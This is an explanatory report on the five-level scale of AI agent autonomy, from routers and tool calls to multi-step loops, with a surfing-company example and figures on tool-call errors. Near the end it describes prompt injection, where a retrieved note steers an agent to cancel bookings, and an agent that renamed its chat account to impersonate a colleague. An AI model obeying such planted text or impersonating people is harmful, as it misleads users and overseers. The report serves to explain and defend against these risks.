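# Levels of AI Agent Autonomy: From Fixed Processors to Agents That Write Their Own Code

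## What does the scale of AI agent autonomy grade?

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model's output determines at least part of what the program does next. Some agents make one small decision, such as which department should get a customer's message. Others choose one action after another for hours, and some write and run new software. Because the word "agent" covers all of these, researchers and engineers have proposed scales that grade autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving its actions.

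The best-known scale has five levels. Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, drew up the first version in December 2024 to guide people who build agents. Four researchers at the same company reworked it in early 2025 and used it to argue that nobody should build the top level. Both versions grade a program's structure by which decisions the developer fixed in advance and which depend on the model while the program runs.

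### The parts of an agent

A large language model takes in text and outputs text. It cannot look up a price or send an email on its own, so a developer has to place it inside an ordinary program whose other code does these things.

That other code consists largely of functions. A function is a named piece of code that does one job when the program calls it, usually with some inputs. For example, a weather function might take a place and a date and return a forecast. Engineers call a function a tool once a model can use it. According to Hugging Face's *Tools*, a guide for programmers, the model needs the tool's name, a description of what it does, the inputs it takes and the type of output it returns. The developer decides which tools an agent has. A program's function set is all the operations it can call, and its control flow is the order in which they run, including branches, repetition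 and stopping.

*What are agents?*, the introduction to Hugging Face's documentation for the agent-building library smolagents, gives the example of a company that sells surfing trips and has to answer customers' messages on its website. If every customer wants either to learn about the trips or to talk to sales, the developer can fix the whole control flow in advance, with a search bar for the first group and a contact form for the second. Hugging Face recommends this design wherever it is good enough, because it uses no model whose mistakes could disrupt the program.

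Then a customer writes that they can come on Monday, but they forgot their passport and may not arrive until Wednesday. They ask whether the company could take them and their things surfing on Tuesday morning, with cancellation insurance. Neither the search bar nor the contact form can handle this request. The answer depends on the weather, the travel distance, which staff are free and what the company's documents contain, and a developer could hardly write a branch for every such message. The suggested solution is an agent that can consult a weather service, a map service, a dashboard of staff availability and the company's knowledge base, with the model determining what to look up as it goes.

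There is no agreement on how much of this a program must do to count as an agent. Hugging Face defines agents as "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow" (LLM meaning large language model) and treats this as a matter of degree. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes that a system accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast basic chatbots, which produce a single output for each query, with agents, which typically carry out many steps without direct human involvement. A program that only forwards the passport message to the right inbox is already an agent to a small degree by Hugging Face's definition, but would hardly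 be one by Anthropic's wording or by the contrast with chatbots. A graded scale makes this border less important, because we can describe what a system does without first deciding whether it is an agent.

### The five levels

Hugging Face's January 2025 newsletter, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, gives the fullest account of the four researchers' version of the scale. It marks the levels with zero to four stars. This report uses the numbers 1 to 5 instead, so a program with no stars is at level 1.

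| Level | Name | What the model's output does | Example code | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Developer: all possible functions and when they run |
| 2 | Router | Determines basic control flow | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Developer: all possible functions. Model: when each one runs |
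| 3 | Tool call | Determines how a function is executed | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Developer: all possible functions and when they run. Model: how they run |
| 4 | Multi-step agent | Controls repetition and whether the program continues | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Developer: the high-level functions available. Model: which to run, when and how |
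| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | Supplies new code, which the program executes | `create_and_run_code(user_request)` | Developer: the high-level functions. Model: all possible functions and when they run |

The code is schematic, and `args` is short for arguments, the inputs to a function. On the surfing site, level 1 could be a model that shortens each message for a member of staff. The site displays the summary and then does the same thing whatever the summary contains. At level 2, the model's output determines whether the passport message goes to the search branch or the sales branch, both of which the developer wrote. At level 3, the model picks a function from a fixed set and fills in its inputs. For instance, it could pick the weather function and fill in the name of the beach and Tuesday's date.

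At level 4, the system returns the forecast to the model, which picks another function, perhaps the staff dashboard, and keeps choosing functions until its output signals that it has enough to answer. The developer's code no longer determines the number or order of steps. At level 5, the model might write a small program, unplanned by anyone at the company, to compare the forecast with the staff rota and the insurance terms, which the system would then run.

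The last column depends on who decides which functions exist, who decides which one runs and when, who decides how it is executed (in practice, with what inputs), and who writes the code. Up to level 4, the developer decides which functions exist and writes the code. However long the surfing agent runs, it cannot issue a refund if none of its functions allows it to. At level 5, the model writes code, including functions that the developer never listed, so both of these responsibilities shift at the same level. Control over how a function is executed passes to the model earlier, at level 3.

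The model's control over which function runs, and when, does not rise steadily with the levels. In the newsletter's scale, the model decides the timing at level 2, the developer at level 3, and the model again at level 4. Level 3 can make sense if the tool call sits at a fixed line of the developer's program, since the developer may then know that some function will run at that point. But in the example code for level 3, the model chooses the tool as well as its inputs, so it already decides which function runs. The levels are best read as a ranking of how much control the model has overall. A higher level does not necessarily give the model more control over every kind of decision, and the scale does not establish that the steps between levels are equal in size.

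The entry for level 5 is also awkward, because the developer still defines the high-level functions even though the model controls all possible functions. People also disagree about how tightly a developer can restrict the code the model writes before the system stops counting as level 5.

### Where the scale came from

Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face published the original table in the December 2024 blog post that launched their smolagents library. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) lists simplicity and support for agents that write their actions in code among the library's features. The table's highest rating was three stars. Staron, a professor of software engineering, copied the table into his blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…*. His copy gives three stars to both multi-step agents and multi-agent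 systems, in which one agent program can start another.

Hugging Face has since changed the grades. Its current documentation gives both tool calls and multi-step agents two stars. Multi-agent systems still have three, as does a new category, code agents, in which the model acts by writing code and can define its own tools. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* still uses the older grading, which gives multi-step agents three stars.

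The four researchers, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, published their adaptation in the January newsletter and then in a February 2025 position paper, which they revised that October. They added a fourth star and the column on control. They also removed multi-agent systems from the scale, treating them as a way of combining systems. This left only the creation of new code at the top level, under the name "fully autonomous agent".

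| Pattern | Stars at launch (of 3) | Stars in current documentation (of 3) | Stars in the researchers' version (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool call | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-step agent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Multi-agent system | 3 | 3 | No row |
| Code agent, or fully autonomous agent | No row | 3 | 4 |

The patterns change much less between versions than their grades do. A loop in which the model decides whether to continue works the same way in each version, but different versions have put it on the same level as a single tool call, on the same level as a multi-agent system, and on a level of its own. This is a reason not to rely on a level number without knowing which table it comes from. Removing multi-agent systems from the scale seems an improvement. When one agent starts another, the number of agents changes, but the kind of decision each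 model makes need not, because the second agent can be just another function for the first to call.

The two groups also wanted the scale for different purposes. In the documentation, it supports the engineering advice to give the model no more control of the workflow than the task needs, because agents are often overkill and models make mistakes. Mitchell and the other researchers wanted to show where people lose control, and they claim in the Hugging Face newsletter that risks grow as a user hands more control to a system. The control column is therefore a little odd, because it divides everything between the developer and the system and has no entry for the user. On the surfing site, the developer decides whether the agent runs in a loop, and the customer who asked about Tuesday may never learn that it does.

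### Autonomy, capability and permission

The missing user matters because a program's level may not match the system's autonomy. Both are also easily confused with capability and permission. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving. Capability is how well a system can do a task, and it is independent of permission, which is what the system's owners allow it to reach or change.

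Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has without changing its capability. An agent that does very well on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can have a great deal if it completes simple, well-defined tasks unattended. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade an agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company authorises it to do. They compare this to an employee who is able to do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval. The second grade can be lower than the first, but not higher. For example, the surfing company could have an agent able to rebook an entire trip but authorise it only to read the staff calendar.

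The five-level scale does not measure capability. A site that only prints the model's output is at level 1 however strong the model is, and a poor model in a loop is at level 4 even if it never answers a customer correctly. The scale also leaves out most of what an agent is permitted to do. Two agents with identical loops are both at level 4, even if one can only read weather forecasts and the other can charge customers' credit cards. Hugging Face lists an agent's tools and where it can act as separate dimensions on which agents differ.

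The scale grades even autonomy only indirectly. If one surfing agent waits for a member of staff to approve every action and another never does, both are at level 4, because the same `while` line describes both. Scales based on the user's role would put them far apart. Handing control flow to a model lets a system act without people, but whether it does depends on what else the developer builds around the loop.

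### Why the researchers speak of autonomy

In the smolagents documentation, the stars measure "agency", by which Hugging Face means the model's influence on the program's workflow. Philosophers usually reserve the word for the capacity to act intentionally, which involves acting for a reason. The customer who asks for Tuesday morning has a reason, since a late arrival could make them miss the trip. People disagree about whether a program that calls a weather function has a reason of its own, but the five levels do not depend on the answer.

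Mitchell and the other researchers use the word "autonomy" to avoid claiming that software has agency of that sort. Autonomy in their sense requires only that a system take steps without a person directing each one, which an observer can check without any theory of the mind. They follow common practice in using some humanlike language in their newsletter, but they warn that describing these systems in terms of knowledge, beliefs and intentions does not entail that they have a mind. Feng and colleagues keep the word "agency" but give it a weaker meaning. They count any impetus for action as an intention, and in their sense an agent with few tools has little agency, however long it runs unsupervised. Words such as "chooses" and "decides" need similar care. When they describe a model at any of the five levels, they mean that the program's next operation depends on the model's output.

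## What do people still decide when a model only sorts requests or calls a tool?

At the first three levels, the model makes at most one decision about what the program does, and the developer decides the rest in advance. The levels differ in how much the program does with the model's text. Suppose the customer in the surfing site's passport message wants to surf on Tuesday, but the model misreads the day as Wednesday. At level 1, a staff member reads a wrong summary. At level 2, the mistake matters only if it changes where the message goes. At level 3, the program looks up the weather for the wrong day.

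### Level 1: the program prints or stores the text

```
summary = ask_model("Shorten this message: " + message)
show_to_staff(summary)
save(summary)
```

The program joins a fixed instruction to the customer's message and sends both to the model. The model returns text, which the program shows to staff and then saves. The developer chose the instruction, the order of the steps and who sees the result, so the model contributes only the text.

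The typical error is a false statement that looks true, and it does harm only if somebody relies on it. ChatGPT works at level 1 when it only answers a question in text. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model that May, put the model's everyday users in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI expected the model to make 52.5% fewer false claims than the previous one on high-stakes questions, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's default model is now more direct, more clear, and less wrong* (2026). That would be a large improvement, but we can't tell from a percentage reduction how many false answers remain, and nothing in a level 1 program would catch them.

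A program that stores a model's text stays at level 1 only as long as no other code acts on that text. If a colleague later writes a nightly job that moves every message whose summary contains "urgent" to the top of the queue, the model's wording determines which messages come first. The company then has a router, perhaps without having planned one.

### Level 2: the text selects a branch

```
label = ask_model("Answer SALES or SEARCH: " + message)
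if label == "SALES":
    open_contact_form()
else:
    search_trips(message)
```

Here the program prompts the model for one of two words, compares the reply with "SALES" and runs one of two branches. The developer wrote both branches, and the model cannot add a third. The developer also decided, maybe without noticing, what happens to a reply that fits neither label. The `else` branch covers everything except the exact word "SALES", so the program starts a search if the model replies "Sales" or explains that the customer needs both. A safer version would test for each word and pass any other reply to a staff member.

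A label that is valid but wrong is more troublesome. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, routing works well when the categories are distinct and a language model or an older kind of classifier can sort requests accurately. For example, a company might separate general questions, refund requests and technical support, and give each its own instructions and tools. Engineers can then improve refund handling without making the technical answers worse. The passport message is a bad fit for routing because it belongs to neither category. The harm from a wrong label depends on what the branches do. On the surfing site, the user gets an unhelpful page, but the same few lines of code could be used to grant or refuse somebody a loan.

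Companies also use routers to choose which AI model should answer. Microsoft offers one in Foundry, its service for building AI applications. This router is a small model, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, that predicts which larger model will do best on a prompt. Microsoft says the router considers attributes such as the prompt's complexity and the type of task. The product's catalogue page, *model-router*, lists GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models it can choose. Developers can limit the router to some of these models and choose whether it favours quality, low cost or a balance of the two.

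People fix the destinations and the router picks among them, although it is not always clear which people decide. Microsoft describes the set of models as fixed for each version of the router, yet two of its pages list different additions to the same version, dated 18 November 2025. A developer who cares which models receive customers' messages should probably choose the subset explicitly. InfoQ (2026) noted that the router selects a model using only text. If a customer attaches a complicated chart and writes "what does this mean?", the chart does not affect which model gets the question.

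The usual reason for routing among models is cost. NVIDIA reports that its router, NeMo Switchyard, completes tasks for roughly a third of what Claude Opus 4.8 alone would cost. But Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose* reports that sending work to too weak a model can cost more than using the stronger one, because smaller models fail more often and produce more invalid tool calls, which must then be corrected.

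In ChatGPT, this decision has recently moved between program and user. In March 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* described automatic switching that could send similar prompts to different models without users knowing which one had answered. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still presented the default as a single system that switched automatically. Now, on the Plus and Pro plans, the fastest setting, Instant, no longer moves to a higher thinking level for complex requests, and subscribers choose the level themselves, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, business customers have a setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking automatically. ChatGPT may also continue with another model once a user reaches a usage limit, but that requires only a counter, which does not make a program a router on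 this scale.

### Level 3: the text names a function and its inputs

```
call = parse(ask_model(message, tool_definitions))
check(call)
result = run_function(call.name, call.arguments)
```

Because a language model returns text, the developer needs a format that ordinary code can take apart. Hugging Face gives the example of a line such as `Action: get_weather(Paris)`. The developer instructs the model to write its calls like this and adds a parser, a piece of code that finds the function's name and inputs in the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and many others use JSON, a text format for labelled data. For the passport message, the model might return this:

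```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"beach": "North Beach", "date": "2026-12-08"}}
```

The developer has to describe the function first. In OpenAI's function calling guide, each definition includes a schema that lists the function's inputs, their types and which ones are required. The schema can also restrict an input to certain values, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for a temperature unit.

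The program sends these definitions to the model together with the customer's message, and the model returns a call. The developer's code then runs the function or refuses to, since the model cannot run it itself. The program sends the forecast to the model in a second request, and the model writes the reply to the customer. That last step works like level 1, and the model can still misreport a correct forecast. The second response may also contain another tool call, and a program that kept running such calls would be a multi-step agent. A developer can prevent this by switching tools off for the second request.

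### What the program can check

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, sets out the check on a call as a short algorithm. It rejects the call if the function's name is not on the developer's list. It then rejects any input that the schema does not declare, any call that lacks a required input, and any value with the wrong type or outside the allowed range. Everything else runs. On the surfing site, the results would look like this:

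| Model's output | Problem | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `get_surf_report` | The site has no such function | Yes |
| `get_weather` with an extra input, `wind` | The schema does not declare this input | Yes |
| `get_weather` without a date | A required input is missing | Yes |
| `get_weather` with the date "soon" | The value is not a date | Yes |
| `get_weather` for Wednesday | The customer asked about Tuesday | No |
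| `get_staff_rota` for Tuesday | The customer asked about the weather | No |

Iyer argues that no check of this kind can catch a valid call to the wrong function. This is true by definition, because such a call has exactly the form of a correct one. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) gives the example of a model that calls `send_sms` when the user asked for an email. It distinguishes such confusion between similar tools from calls to unrelated tools and from invented tool names, which tend to follow the naming habits of the model's training data.

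Errors that pass a format check are common. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 750 tasks that each involved a single tool call. The most accurate model got 91.2% right. It supplied a plausible but wrong value in 4.12% of tasks and invented a function or an input in only 0.27%. If we add up the categories, a format check could have caught about half of its errors (wrong types, missing inputs, invented names and broken syntax) but would have missed the rest, which were wrong values and needless calls.

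Having to choose among several Python functions, rather than being given only one, lowered this model's accuracy only from 97.5% to 96%, but its accuracy with Java functions was just 65%. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) likewise found that most models rarely call nonexistent functions or supply too many inputs. Yeats and colleagues tested freely downloadable models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models probably make fewer errors overall.

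Developers can prevent many format errors instead of catching them afterwards. OpenAI recommends a strict mode, which makes the model's calls follow the schema reliably rather than on a best-effort basis. Iyer compared the two approaches on ten models, using prompts designed to provoke mistakes. The models invented a function 34 times when they wrote JSON freely and 3 times when the service enforced a schema, with all 3 coming from two of the weakest models. Larger models were not generally safer when they wrote freely, and even Claude Opus 4.8 made errors on 13% of the prompts. Because the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, these figures are better for comparing the two formats than for predicting how often errors would occur in ordinary use.

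An enforced format can cause other problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that on tasks requiring several functions, models in dedicated function-calling modes made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that received their tools in an ordinary prompt.

When a call fails the check, the developer decides what happens next. OpenAI's sample code stops with the error "Unknown function". The program could also pass the request to a person, or return the error to the model for another attempt. Hugging Face's *Building good agents* shows how to make another attempt more likely to succeed. Its improved weather tool gives the date format in both the description and the error message, and returns the forecast as a sentence with units. The poor version's description omits the date format, and the tool returns only a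 list of three numbers. A developer who allows retries should also limit them, because otherwise the model's output will determine how long the program runs.

Iyer describes executing an invented call as an unbounded action. This seems too strong for a program like the surfing site's, since an invented name has no code behind it and would normally cause an error. I would worry more about a valid call that refunds the wrong amount. Ordinary code can catch some of these mistakes if the developer knows what to test for, such as by refusing any refund larger than the price paid.

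Yeats and colleagues tried a more general method, training a simple classifier to recognise wrong calls from the model's internal activity. For the largest models, a classifier set to catch 90% of wrong calls also flagged about a third of the correct ones. That many false alarms might be tolerable when choosing which calls a person should check, but the classifier would be a poor basis for blocking calls automatically.

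### Who chooses the function at level 3?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give people control over "what functions are done" at level 3, although the example code for that level lets the model choose the tool. The entry makes sense if it refers to the whole set of functions, which people fix, rather than the one that runs. This reading also fits the paper's discussion of security, in which developers control the code that an agent can access at each of the first four levels.

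Some real programs fit the literal wording, however. OpenAI lets developers force the model to call one particular function, so that it supplies only the inputs. By default, the model may call zero, one or several functions. Developers can also require at least one call, restrict the model to some of the functions, or allow at most one call at a time. Two programs at level 3 can therefore differ in who chooses the function, so a description of such a program should include these settings as well as its level.

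### Counting what the program can do

One way to compare the levels is to count the things a program could do in response to a message. The level 1 program does one thing, whatever text it prints, and the router with two branches can do two. Suppose the surfing site has 5 tools, each with 100 possible inputs, which for the weather tool could be the combinations of 10 beaches and 10 dates. A single call can then do any of 5 × 100 = 500 things. If the model may also decline to call a tool, there are 501 possibilities, and if the developer forces it to use the weather tool, there are 100.

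For a program that makes one tool call, a developer can count the possible calls by multiplying the numbers of allowed values for each tool's inputs, then adding the results for all the tools. With 500 possible calls, the developer could list them all before launch and remove any that should never happen.

This stops being practical as soon as an input is free text. If a tool sends an email of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, there are 27<sup>100</sup> possible emails, or about 10<sup>143</sup>. The developer still chooses which functions exist, but that gives much less control when one of them will send whatever the model writes. OpenAI's guide includes a tool that accepts arbitrary Python code, and with a tool like that, a fixed list of functions hardly limits what the model can do.

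The count is also a poor measure of harm, because 499 of the 500 possible calls might look something up while the other might cancel a customer's holiday.

### When to leave the model out

Hugging Face's engineers advise developers to "just code everything" when something like the search bar and the contact form is enough. Even for routers, they suggest writing the code without an agent library, because developers will understand and control the result better. They think ready-made components become necessary only with tool calls and loops, which need things like a parser and a memory.

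The same advice applies inside an agent. If the surfing agent always needs both the travel distance and the weather for a new surf spot, Hugging Face recommends one function that fetches both, so the model makes one call instead of two. This reduces cost, delay and the risk of error. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in any value the program already has. If the customer has selected an order from a menu, ordinary code should pass the order number to the refund function. On the surfing site, if a customer has already clicked on a beach, the model only has to supply the date, which cuts the weather tool's possible inputs from 100 to 10.

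Anthropic also recommends the simplest solution that works, which may not involve an agent. It warns that agentic systems often perform better but are slower and cost more, and it finds that a single model call with relevant documents and examples is usually enough. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when developers call their models, so their advice to rely on models less deserves some extra weight.

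Hugging Face goes too far in calling the fixed workflow "100% reliable", because ordinary code has bugs and customers sometimes fill in the wrong form. The advantage of a fixed workflow is that the developer can trace which path a click will take and test it beforehand. The advice also depends on foreseeing the cases, and nobody foresaw the passport message. Hugging Face recommends adding flexibility when the fixed workflow falls short too often, but leaves the developer to judge what counts as "too often". The surfing company could start with the search bar and the contact form, and count the messages that neither can handle.

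## What changes when the model chooses each next step?

At level 4, the developer puts the tool call inside a loop whose length depends on the model. This lets the program handle requests like the passport message. It also makes the program much harder to test, because an early mistake can affect everything after it.

### The loop, line by line

Hugging Face gives the loop in five lines of schematic code:

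```
memory = [user_defined_task]
while llm_should_continue(memory):
    action = llm_get_next_action(memory)
    observations = execute_action(action)
    memory += [action, observations]
```

The first line creates a list, the memory, that contains only the task. The second line sends the memory to the model to find out whether to continue. The third line gets an action from the model, usually a tool call like those at level 3, and the fourth runs it. The last line adds the action and its result to the memory, and the program returns to the second line.

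One request to the model often covers both the second and third lines. The developer includes a function for finishing, and the loop ends when the model calls it. According to Hugging Face's *How do multi-step agents work?*, on each pass the smolagents library turns the memory into chat messages, sends them to the model, extracts the action from the reply, runs it, logs the result, and then runs any extra functions the developer has attached.

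Suppose the surfing site's agent has its four tools (weather, maps, staff and documents) and a function that sends a reply and ends the run. The passport message might lead to these steps:

| Step | Action | Result added to the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the weather for North Beach on Tuesday | Good waves until 11:00, then strong wind |
| 2 | Get the staff free on Tuesday morning | One instructor, from 8:00 to 10:00 |
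| 3 | Search the documents for "cancellation insurance" | The insurance excludes delays caused by missing travel documents |
| 4 | Search the documents for "change date" | Customers can move a lesson for free until 18:00 the day before |
| 5 | Reply and finish | None, because the run ends |

The reply offers Tuesday at 8:00, warns that the insurance would not cover a passport delay, and tells the customer to move the lesson by Monday evening if necessary. Only the result of step 3 gave the model a reason to look for the rules on changing dates. It never used the map. If the weather service had forecast a storm, the model might have replied after a single call.

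### ReAct, workflows and agents

The usual form of this loop comes from *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2022). They prompted a language model to alternate between thoughts and actions, and added an observation after each action. A thought here is text that changes nothing outside the program but stays in memory for later steps. For questions about Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The researchers stopped runs after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not help. ReAct did better than reasoning without actions at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that combine several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). One frequent failure was that the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions.

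In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which the developer's code fixes the paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. This distinction does not quite match the boundary between levels 3 and 4. A program that makes ten model calls in a fixed order is a workflow, and it is at level 1 if no output affects what runs next. But Anthropic also calls it a workflow when one model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the two repeat. If the critic's output determines when they stop, the five-level scale should put that program at level 4, because a model controls the repetition. The passport agent is an agent by either standard because the model controls the path and its length.

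### Longer runs and larger memories

Current agents can run for much longer than seven steps. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article from November 2026, covers tasks that take days or weeks, and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions. These agents don't have to be computing all the time. According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the company's platform saves an agent's state, shuts it down while it waits, and wakes it when a message arrives or an alarm goes off. The surfing agent could stay shut down until Monday evening and then check whether the customer has arrived.

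*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information persists between steps or sessions. A model that takes in little text at once can still be used to finish a long task if the program running it keeps summarising the record, though a summary may omit something that matters later.

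Keeping more notes is not always better. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports on an experiment in which Anthropic's models played the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had filled over 400 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model overall, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the notes mattered. In a more informative run, a model recorded a building's location wrongly and kept getting lost when it left the building. It reached the next town only after an offline review had compared the notes with the original log and corrected them.

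An agent may make mistakes even when its record is correct. Researchers at Meta found that agents repeat failed commands and break constraints they had already noted, sometimes with the information still in the text the model receives, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*. To address this, the researchers use a second agent that reviews recent steps at fixed intervals and decides whether to send the first one a reminder.

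### Why the developer cannot foresee every run

A developer could check all 500 possible calls in the level 3 example, but ten such calls in a row give 500<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, possible sequences. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 31 billion years.

This number somewhat overstates the problem. Many sequences are equivalent, because it rarely matters whether the agent looks up the weather or the staff first. The developer can also still rule out an action in every sequence by leaving out its function.

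Harm that depends on a combination of operations is much harder to rule out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways. On the surfing site, the model could read one customer's home address with the bookings tool and send it to another customer with the messaging tool. To prevent this, the developer has to anticipate the case and write a rule that checks earlier steps as well as the current call.

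### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake, then all *N* steps succeed with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task a model completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For *s* = 0.5, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% extends this from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that barely shows on a single-step test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

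However, errors are not really independent. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, even though they had the list and the instructions. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

Other evidence suggests that the formula can be too pessimistic. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks that involve calling online services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons. A model that can handle the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later parts too, so failures cluster rather than occurring independently. They also graded chains mainly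 on the final result and did not require every intermediate step. Among the chains that passed a screen for suspect tasks, the typical successful run used only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so 20 is a doubtful exponent. The 37% figure is better treated as a baseline for comparison than as a forecast for a real agent.

### What checking and retrying change

Suppose the program checks each step before it takes effect and has the model retry once if it finds an error. The second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, and the check never rejects a correct step. If the check catches a share *c* of the errors, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × *c* × 0.99.

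| Share of errors caught | Success per step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.495% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.891% | 90% |
| All | 99.99% | 99% |

An imperfect check therefore helps a great deal. An agent can also repair some of its errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a simple model. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run containing an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% survive. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the comparison shows how much survival depends on noticing mistakes.

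Agents often fail to notice errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover.

In one published run, an agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Each of those turns was consistent with the belief that Alex had received the question.

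Retrying can also do harm if the first attempt worked. If the surfing agent charges a card and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt could charge the customer twice. In a benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A common safeguard is to give each request a unique key, so that the receiving service can ignore a repeat. This is less reliable with agents, because the model writes the request again and the new version may not match the old key.

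*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used voting to check each step of a very long task. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system sampled answers from a model until one answer led every other by *k* votes. By the paper's formula, if votes are independent and each has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

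But the developers fixed the size and number of steps in advance, so by Anthropic's distinction this is closer to a workflow than to an agent. Nobody could divide up the passport request this way without first knowing what the insurance terms said.

### What people still control

Besides fixing the function set, the developer can limit the loop:

```
while steps < 20 and cost < 2.00 and llm_should_continue(memory):
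```

This version calls the model only if the run has used fewer than 20 steps and cost less than two dollars. The model can end the run early but cannot extend it past either limit, although the last step may push the cost slightly over budget. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, smolagents stops at 20 steps by default. Developers can also interrupt a run, attach code that runs after every step, and supply tests that a final answer must pass.

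Limits are good at ending loops like the one ReAct's model fell into, but they don't prevent or correct a wrong booking at step 2. A limit set too low will also cut off useful work. With a maximum of four steps, the passport agent would find everything it needed but never reply, unless the developer had set the program to pass unfinished cases to staff.

An agent can also stop to ask a person for help, but developers probably shouldn't count on this. Wan and colleagues gave their models one function for asking a question and another for reporting that they were stuck. In 219 failed runs on 20-subtask chains, the models used either function only seven times. The tasks could be solved without help, which partly justifies not asking, but the models also rarely used the functions on chains that no model ever passed.

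### How outside text can steer later steps

Everything in the memory can influence the model's next action, including text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. For example, an agent searching the company's documents for insurance terms might find an old note telling staff to cancel any booking without a passport number. Because the note is in the same memory as the customer's request, the model may treat it as an instruction. A program that makes one lookup and then replies could at worst give a bad answer, but an agent running in a loop could go on to cancel a booking.

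Someone could also plant such text deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as keeping information that helps with a decision separate from the authority to act. They note that misleading text can come from retrieved documents, the tools themselves, or stored memories that last into later sessions. The fixed function set still limits what such text can cause.

### When one agent starts another

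In smolagents, the developer gives the second agent a name and a description, and the first agent calls it by name like any other tool. For example, the surfing agent might send the insurance question to an agent that searches only legal documents and get the answer back as a tool result.

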